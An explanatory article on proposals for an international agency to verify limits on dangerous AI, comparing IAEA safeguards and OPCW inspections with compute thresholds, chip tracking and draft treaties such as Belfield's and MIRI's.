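# An international agency to enforce limits on dangerous AI, modelled on the IAEA and the OPCW

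## What do the IAEA and the OPCW do, and why are they models for AI?

An "IAEA for AI" is a proposed international agency that would check whether states and companies keep to agreed limits on the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. It is also modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the global ban on chemical weapons. As of December 2026, no such agency exists. The proposal addresses an old problem in arms control. A government will hold back from a useful and dangerous technology only if it is fairly sure that its rivals are holding back too, and it will seldom rely on their promises alone.

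Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models. Three of the models build agreement on science, political norms or regulation. The other four are enforcement, emergency response, joint research and the sharing of benefits. The enforcement model, which they call "enforcement of standards or restrictions", is meant to prevent the production, spread or irresponsible use of a dangerous technology. Its mechanisms are bans and moratoria, nonproliferation regimes, export-control lists, monitoring and verification, licensing, and registers that track key materials. Maas and Villalobos also include confidence-building measures, which let states see each other's activities. "Enforcement" here covers everything that makes a limit hold, not just the punishment of violators.

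Maas and Villalobos call the IAEA the most prominent example of this model and single out its Department of Safeguards. They list the OPCW among promising examples that writers on AI have seldom discussed.

Both agencies oversee materials that have lawful commercial uses, such as running a reactor or making pesticides, but could also go into weapons. Their inspectors have to tell one use from the other without exposing commercial or military secrets, and inspectors of AI developers would face much the same problem. The underlying treaties differ in whom they bind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while the rest renounce them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

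### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA uses a system called safeguards to detect diversion of nuclear material. The NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to make a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, under which it declares all its nuclear material and provides the design of each facility that holds any. Inspectors then check that each facility matches its design, a step that NTI, a US nuclear security organisation, lists as design information verification. From then on, the operator records the material entering and leaving the facility, and the state reports the changes to the agency.

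Material accountancy is the audit of that ledger. For each accounting period, inspectors look at the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The closing stock is the amount staff find when they measure everything in the plant. The difference between this amount and the amount in the records should be zero at a store of sealed fuel rods, because staff can count the rods. It is rarely zero at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks in the pipes.

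The IAEA decides how large a gap matters using a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope. For low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the material needs much more work before it can go into a bomb.

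The IAEA's detection goals specify time as well as weight. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. For low-enriched uranium, the goal is a year. The IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* reports that 230,754 significant quantities of material were under safeguards in 2022.

Accountancy alone cannot always meet these goals. Suppose a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent. The uncertainty is then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, and a theft within that margin could go undetected. So inspectors also put seals on containers and equipment and leave cameras running between visits. Georgia Tech, in an account of inspectors' equipment, calls the result continuity of knowledge, a chain of verification over time that breaks once someone removes the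 cameras or opens the seals. After North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009, outsiders had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data.

The IAEA's inspection work is extensive and mostly routine. In 2023 it carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, which took 14,302 days. It checked 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and collected 600 environmental samples, which laboratories can test for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. A core group of over 275 inspectors travels to do this work.

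These checks only test what a state has declared. A government with a secret plant would leave it off the list, as Iraq did before 1991. In response to that weakness, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol also reports on its uranium mines, on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and on the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to places beyond the declared stocks, normally at 24 hours' notice. The protocol is voluntary. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force also had Additional Protocols in force (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). In a June 2026 statement to the Board, the EU called a comprehensive agreement together with the protocol the current standard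 of verification.

The five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) face much lighter rules. Each has made a "voluntary offer" listing civilian facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency picks some of them. Military stocks are excluded and nobody audits all of these states' nuclear material, so safeguards do not restrict their weapons programmes. An AI agency with similar rules would fully inspect every country except those leading in AI.

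Each year the IAEA draws a separate conclusion about most of the states under safeguards. For each state, a small team of staff called the state evaluation group reviews the state's own declarations, inspectors' findings, and outside material such as scientific papers, trade data and commercial satellite images. The group also identifies the ways the state could acquire material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. The IAEA sorts these "acquisition paths" into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). It inspects short paths, and those that involve sensitive material, more often.

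The IAEA's conclusions vary in strength. For 2022 it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 74 states. It could vouch only for the declared material in 106 others, and only for material in selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states. In 2024 the IAEA reached a conclusion for 175 of 190 states. The other 15 had little or no declared nuclear material and an outdated form of agreement that suspends most of the agency's rights to check.

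If inspectors find that a state has broken its agreement, they report to the director general, who takes the matter to the Board of Governors. The Board is made up of 35 member states, so the response to a technical finding is a political decision. Under the agency's Statute, the Board calls on the state to comply and reports the breach to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It can also cut off technical assistance and suspend the state's membership privileges. The Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states hold vetoes, decides on sanctions and force. The Board and the Council can follow a case at the same time. For example, the director general addressed the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, to both.

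### How OPCW inspections work

The CWC also starts from declarations. Its parties had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023. The chemical industry remains, and no treaty could shut it down, so the Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

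The rules depend on a chemical's schedule and how much of it a site makes. A government must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, and inspectors may visit once output passes 200 tonnes. Governments must also declare many plants that make no scheduled chemicals, because their equipment could produce one.

The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, choose which declared plants to visit. They normally carry out 241 industry inspections a year, though the plan for 2024 and 2025 was 200. When inspectors arrive, they hear a briefing of up to three hours on the plant, its safety rules and its confidential areas. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, they then have a right to unimpeded access within their mandate, and may question staff and read records. They check that the declaration is accurate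 and that nobody is secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much stronger instrument for suspicions about a particular place, the challenge inspection. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives every party the right to demand one at any site, declared or not, on the territory of any other party, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The request goes to the director-general and the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, at the same time. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all the Council's members (31 votes) decide to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. By contrast, a "special inspection" by the IAEA needs the state's consent or a decision of the Board.

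The timetable is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a part of the treaty's Verification Annex:

- The state learns of the site at least 12 hours before the team reaches its border.
- Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must begin to log all vehicles that leave the site.
- Within 36 hours it must bring the team to the perimeter. If the two sides disagree about where the perimeter runs, they have 72 more hours to argue.
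- Within 108 hours of arrival, it must let the team in.

With the minimum notice, a state could have five days between learning which site will be inspected and letting inspectors in. Declared plants have to admit them sooner.

Inside the site, inspectors work under "managed access". The state must allow as much access as it can, but it may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the thing does not violate the Convention. Some of these concessions would suit an AI treaty badly, because inspectors would be there to examine the computers.

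No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have preferred improvised missions, in Syria and elsewhere, often at the invitation of the country concerned. The rules give governments some reasons for caution, because a government that requests an inspection has to disclose the information behind its suspicion and may have to help pay for the inspection if the Council decides that it abused the right. Some US officials and outside analysts have argued that the power will lose its deterrent effect if states don't use it. Preparations were also incomplete, as the OPCW was still waiting for 51 states to name the points of entry that an inspection team would use.

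The OPCW's director-general told the Executive Council in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that the Secretariat, its staff, has no power to start an investigation into alleged use of chemical weapons on its own initiative, and that only the member states can take decisive action.

### The two bodies compared

The OPCW is much smaller than the IAEA. IDSA (2017), an Indian defence research institute, put the OPCW's staff at about 420, while the IAEA has about 2,500 employees according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. Many IAEA employees work on nuclear power, medicine and safety and do not carry out inspections. The OPCW is also short of money. In *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Deutsch (2026) reported in November that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing, largely because the United States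 had not paid its dues.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty | IAEA Statute (1957); safeguards duties under the NPT (1968) | CWC (in force 1997) |
| What inspectors count | Nuclear material, in significant quantities | Scheduled chemicals, by tonnage, and the plants that could make them |
| Who may trigger an inspection | The agency; a special inspection needs the state's consent or a Board decision | The Secretariat for routine visits; any member state for a challenge inspection |
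| Who decides on a breach | Board of Governors (35 states) | Executive Council (41 states) and the conference of all parties |
| Staff | About 2,500, of whom over 275 are inspectors | About 420 (2017) |
| Inspections a year | 3,136 field verifications (2023) | 200 industry inspections planned for 2025; normally 241 |

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has much power to punish violators. After a challenge inspection, the OPCW's Executive Council reviews the report and may send recommendations to the conference of all parties. The conference can suspend a violator's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures to its members and, in grave cases, bring the matter to the United Nations. Inspectors from both agencies supply evidence, but states decide whether to impose sanctions or use force.

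### What an AI agency would count

Inspectors need something to measure, and for AI the most likely candidate is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their systems. Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule bans a run or requires approval for it. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold for a milder purpose, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI training. Ten thousand of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A limit on FLOP therefore also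 limits how many chips may work together and for how long, and inspectors can count chips. But a compute threshold has a weaker basis than the significant quantity, because the physics of fission fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the computation needed for a dangerous AI system has to be estimated and falls as developers find more efficient methods.

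## What powers would an AI agency have?

The idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA began with legal scholars, among them Reinmar Nindler and Simon Chesterman, who in 2021 called for an "International Artificial Intelligence Agency". *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued more generally that a new international regulator would need binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions, because AI weapons and data mining affect national security and one country's AI policy affects others.

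In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They proposed that an international authority oversee projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers release their models.

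UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen founded by Nelson Mandela, called for an international AI safety body that year. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a July 2023 paper by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, describes an organisation that would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance. The researchers, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, warned that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult.

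The calls continued in 2026. In February, Altman told the AI summit in New Delhi that the world may need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July, Guterres called for far-reaching worldwide controls (Global Issues, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026). In September, Robinson and Üzümcü argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü led the OPCW when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013.

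Most of these calls left the agency's powers vague, but three proposals are much more specific. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence.

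| | International AI Organization | International AI Agency | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
| What it limits | Civilian AI that falls short of international standards | Unsafe or insecure training of the largest models | Large training runs, and research that leads toward superintelligence |
| Whom it inspects | National regulators | Companies and data centres | Data centres, chip factories and researchers |
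| Who decides | The organisation certifies; states impose trade bans | Governments agree on standards; the agency checks compliance | The United States and China, by consensus |

### Certifying countries

GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* proposes an International AI Organization that would examine whether a country's AI rules meet international standards and whether the national regulator enforces them, and then grant or refuse a certificate. It would not inspect AI companies itself. The proposal is modelled on three existing bodies that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering. The aviation body, for instance, audits governments' oversight of their airlines and leaves the airlines themselves to national inspectors.

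Trager and colleagues suggest that states ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from a country without a certificate. A manufacturer that relied on such AI could lose foreign customers even if it sold no AI itself. In the stronger version of the plan, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law to earn a certificate. Each new member would then close its market to these goods, so countries that stayed out would lose more export markets as membership grew.

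This arrangement needs few international inspectors, but it depends on honest national regulators. It also covers only civilian AI, not systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. A government could take a dangerous project outside the rules by moving it to the defence ministry.

### Monitoring companies and data centres

Belfield's agency is closer to the IAEA, because it would check individual firms and facilities. It would focus on frontier AI, meaning the largest models yet trained, which only a few companies can afford to build. By 2024, several governments had settled on about 10^26 FLOP of training compute as the threshold for extra scrutiny.

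Like the IAEA, the agency would have a mandate both to promote the use of frontier AI, for example by helping poorer countries with skills and computing equipment, and to develop safety standards and monitor compliance. Monitoring would begin with unintrusive methods, such as comparing what companies publish with what they have promised. Cryptographic checks could later show how much computation chips are doing without revealing what they are computing. Inspectors might eventually visit the largest data centres and test randomly chosen chips for tampering. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that did not join.

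Belfield expected the agency to grow out of existing institutions in five phases:

1. Government AI safety institutes evaluate the generation of models that includes GPT-5.
2. The institutes develop their international network and share data and testing methods.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at the regular AI summits.
4. Monitoring of compliance begins, with trials of remote methods.
5. Auditors and inspectors make trial visits to data centres.

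By late 2026 the plan had reached roughly its third phase, and the last two phases had not begun. British and American institutes tested GPT-5 in 2025, and the international network has met since November 2024. Governments held summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 but did not agree on binding safeguards.

Belfield thought the agency would most likely include the United States and its allies but not China, because the two powers were generally hostile to each other, China objected to US controls on chip exports, and Western countries feared espionage. Such an agency could harmonise rules among friendly countries, but it could not tell the US government what Chinese developers were doing or reassure the Chinese government about American ones.

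### Halting progress toward superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would create an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, and a Coalition Technical Body to do the daily work. The Council could admit other members later. It would set policy and the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint the Technical Body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. The Council would need consensus to make proactive decisions, and each Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

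If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on training, unmonitored chips or research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The limits on training depend on the total computation and on whether the model is new. Pre-training is the initial training of a model on large amounts of data. Post-training is any later training that changes it, and the term also covers all further training of models that existed before the agreement. The rules are:

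- Up to 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a run needs approval in advance and is subject to monitoring.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- For post-training, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are far below the current frontier. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and would have needed no approval, while GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, twenty times the ceiling. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. People could keep using those models, but the lower limit for post-training is meant to stop developers from improving them much. The Technical Body could allow work above the ceiling if it considers the work safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

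Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities, but they chose to limit the computation used to train it because nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They set the limit low to allow for that uncertainty and for better algorithms.

Inspectors would also not have to prove a developer's intentions, because the agreement would treat any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

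#### Control of the chips

To enforce the training limits, the agreement would control where AI chips are kept. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A developer with an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could still evade the approval requirement, because reaching 10^22 FLOP would take about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. These estimates assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' maximum speed.

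Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and register them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The Technical Body would also track new chips from the factory onward, and any plant it could not monitor would have to stop production. If it could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

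#### How a training run would get approval

Suppose a French company wants to train a language model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the ceiling and somewhat more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. It plans to use 1,000 H100s, so training would take about six days at the speed assumed above. France has joined the agreement, and the chips are in a declared data centre.

France first reports the plan to the Technical Body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. The Technical Body's staff examine the data under supervision, and can refuse the run if they do not get enough access. They also approve in advance any small changes the company may make during training.

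American and Chinese inspectors then go to the data centre. They check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the Technical Body maintains. A new training algorithm would fail this check even if the run were small enough. Inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing before it starts, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The article on training sets no deadline for their answer. A French company would therefore need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors, and would have to show them its code.

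During a training run, the Technical Body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. It can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. After training, the Technical Body can require tests of the finished model, partly to find out whether training with 5 × 10^23 FLOP now produces more dangerous models than it used to. If so, it could propose lower limits.

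If the company instead wanted to spend 5 × 10^23 FLOP on improving an existing model, the run would be illegal without a special exception, because it would use five times the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP.

#### Restrictions on research

A ban on large training runs would gradually lose its effect if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computation. So the agreement restricts research as well. It covers four kinds of work:

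- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the computation limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or as controlled, meaning researchers could continue it under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, and would set penalties for those who did. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and auditors from both countries could work inside high-risk organisations. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal if it did not advance general AI abilities.

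The proposed research restrictions go well beyond what the IAEA and the OPCW do, and would prevent much of the chip industry's normal work on better AI processors. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. They note that American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

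### Could the United States or China block an inspection of itself?

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues base challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse the voting rule. The Convention requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection, and neither the accusing state nor the accused may take part in that vote. Under Articles III and X of the draft, an inspection goes ahead only if every member of the Council agrees. The draft does not require a member to stand aside from the vote when the suspected site is on its own territory.

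Either power could therefore protect a secret data centre at home or in an allied country by withholding its consent, because the rule applies to inspections everywhere. The inspected country must also approve the members of the inspection team, although the Technical Body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors in advance.

Once the Council has agreed, the draft is stricter than the Convention. The country must open the site within 24 hours, whereas a state under the Convention may have about five days. In the meantime, officials from another member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

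Scher and colleagues propose a partial answer to the problem of blocked inspections. The United States and China would each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services, and the Technical Body would have to give both countries all its information. Each country would also promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar equipment. Refusing an inspection would probably increase suspicion, but it would still keep inspectors out of the building where the evidence might be.

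### Responses to a breach

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects another of cheating notifies that government, the Director-General and the Council. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to investigate.

If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Protective Actions include cyberattacks on an AI project, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They are meant as a last resort, so except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

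Under the draft agreement, a government does not need the Council's permission to take Protective Actions, but it does need credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Its response must be necessary and proportionate, and it must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards. China could veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre, but the agreement would still allow the United States to bomb the building if it met these conditions.

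### Making development safe, or stopping it

Belfield, like Trager and colleagues, wants AI development to continue under common standards. Belfield argues that evaluations can show how dangerous each generation of models is, and that governments can tighten the rules as evidence comes in. Scher and colleagues reject that approach for systems close to superintelligence. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make such systems share human values, so no regulator can write a standard that would make them safe. They also warn that a model could become dangerous before anyone had tested it.

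Scher and colleagues' plan could nevertheless begin with similar steps. On their gradual route to the full agreement, the United States and China would first share information, set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. The plans would diverge once a developer wanted to build a more powerful model and the tests looked reassuring. Belfield's agency could let the run go ahead, but under the MIRI draft it would stay illegal, possibly for decades, until researchers had a record of years of success in solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

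## Could inspectors tell whether a limit had been broken?

A safety standard and a ban both depend on inspectors who can detect a breach. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that IAEA-style verification could not do this for AI. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh these materials, and the traces they leave can expose secret work. AI is mostly software, which people can copy, and the chips that train a medical model can also train a dangerous one.

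The usual reply is that training a frontier model takes a lot of hardware and power, even if the result is a file. Belfield estimated that a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100s and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain also have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each of the civilian goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls because they could help make a weapon.

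*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names some of these firms. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An agency could therefore monitor new chips as they leave a handful of factories. But Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of computation, and he concedes that much better algorithms would weaken his argument.

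### Counting the chips

Material accountancy, the IAEA's audit of nuclear stocks, suits new chips well. Chips can be counted one by one, whereas nuclear powder is hard to account for fully because some of it sticks in a plant's pipes. Inspectors could therefore register each chip and follow it from the factory to a data centre.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think that researchers could trace all but about a million. In the IAEA's terms, the "material unaccounted for" would be about 5 per cent of the stock. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require governments to register any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and a million H100s would be enough for more than 60,000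 clusters of 16.

Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific data centres, although it looked only for large sites.

Satellites can help inspectors find big data centres, because their cooling equipment is conspicuous. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single image classifier, which found every site above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Still, a site just small enough to be missed might hold almost 10,000 H100s, which at half their maximum speed could reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than two and a half days. For smaller sites, an agency would have to rely more on sales records, building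 permits, declarations and whistleblowers.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites would remain feasible if governments lowered the limits, but that efforts to find existing chips outside the system would be the first to fail. They also warn that outside observers could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

### Finding out what the chips computed

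Even a complete register of chips would not show whether anyone had broken a training limit. Making weapons-grade uranium may leave particles that inspectors can collect years later, but a chip used for an illegal training run looks the same afterwards as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors therefore need to monitor how chips are used as well as where they are.

Location is the easier of the two to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists site visits as an established but invasive method, and video tours as a somewhat less invasive alternative. A newer method, which does not require the owner to admit anyone to the building, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server.

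An agency could begin by sending inspectors to check how chips are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale of assurance for AI audits. The top level, which is not yet feasible, combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

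Researchers are working on ways to monitor chips without reading everything on them. One method, from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), works in three steps:

1. The inspecting side captures all data that enters or leaves a data centre.
2. It stores a time-stamped "hash" of the data, a short code that changes if the data change.
3. On request, the operator shows that the work it declared matches the recorded traffic.

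If the two match, the inspectors can be satisfied that the cluster did no undeclared work. They would still need to decide whether the declared work was legal, and they could not use this method to find other data centres.

None of this amounts to a finished inspection system. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that chip monitoring must get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by researchers from several countries, also call for more research and testing. Barnett suggests that if governments did not trust the monitoring, they could let inspectors see all the work on their chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but it would also stop the medical model.

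More intrusive checks also expose more secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares the problem to the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. The paper argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, because each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. An AI agency could report how likely a breach was, but governments would likewise have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

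### Which of the IAEA's tools could an AI agency use?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined the agency's methods one at a time. She listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and grouped them by the source of the information: the state itself, the agency's own inspections, or other material such as news and trade data. For each tool she looked for an equivalent in two areas, the development of models and the hardware they run on. She then considered four kinds of feasibility:

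- technical: how complex the tool would be to build
- institutional: whether it would need cooperation between countries
- political: who would be willing and able to use it
- temporal: whether it could be ready within a year or would take much longer

Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail, including a database of open-source information, which she rates as highly feasible. The IAEA's version searches the web for news, company announcements and scientific papers, and adds new items twice a day. Analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI version could track new models, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

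Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states already send the IAEA more trade data than their agreements require, and AI companies publish "system cards" that describe the abilities and risks of new models. Companies could also report misuse or the results of safety tests. Some would do so to avoid stricter laws, but the scheme would depend on their goodwill.

Hardware inventories would be the closest equivalent of the IAEA's lists of nuclear material. Companies would confidentially report every chip, server and storage device in a data centre. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

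These ratings measure how easily someone could start using a tool now, and a tool that is easy to start using may be poor at catching violators. A public database would probably miss a secret training run, and a company breaking the rules would be unlikely to report itself. Hardware inventories would be more useful to inspectors. Their low rating is a weak argument against an AI agency, because creating the agency would remove the main obstacle to using them.

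### Who should do the inspecting?

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA safeguards cover civilian nuclear programmes, while arms control verification lets states check each other's compliance with agreements such as missile limits. A US-China agreement to limit AI training would be closer to arms control, because each government would mainly want to know what the other's leading developers were doing.

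In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. In bilateral treaties, the two parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In multilateral treaties, an international body carried out the inspections in 47 per cent of cases. International bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

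Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, organised like the OPCW but with continuous monitoring. They propose three layers:

- **A global monitoring network.** It would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteer.
- **On-site inspections.** Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites, and would also respond to unusual data or a request from a government.
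- **Automatic challenge inspections.** Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection without any government having to accuse another.

The trigger is meant to be automatic so that inspections don't depend on a state requesting them, as the OPCW's challenge inspections do. No state has ever requested one. The trigger would be hard to calibrate. Large data centres draw power steadily day and night, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. A sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many innocent sites, but making it less sensitive could mean missing a violation.

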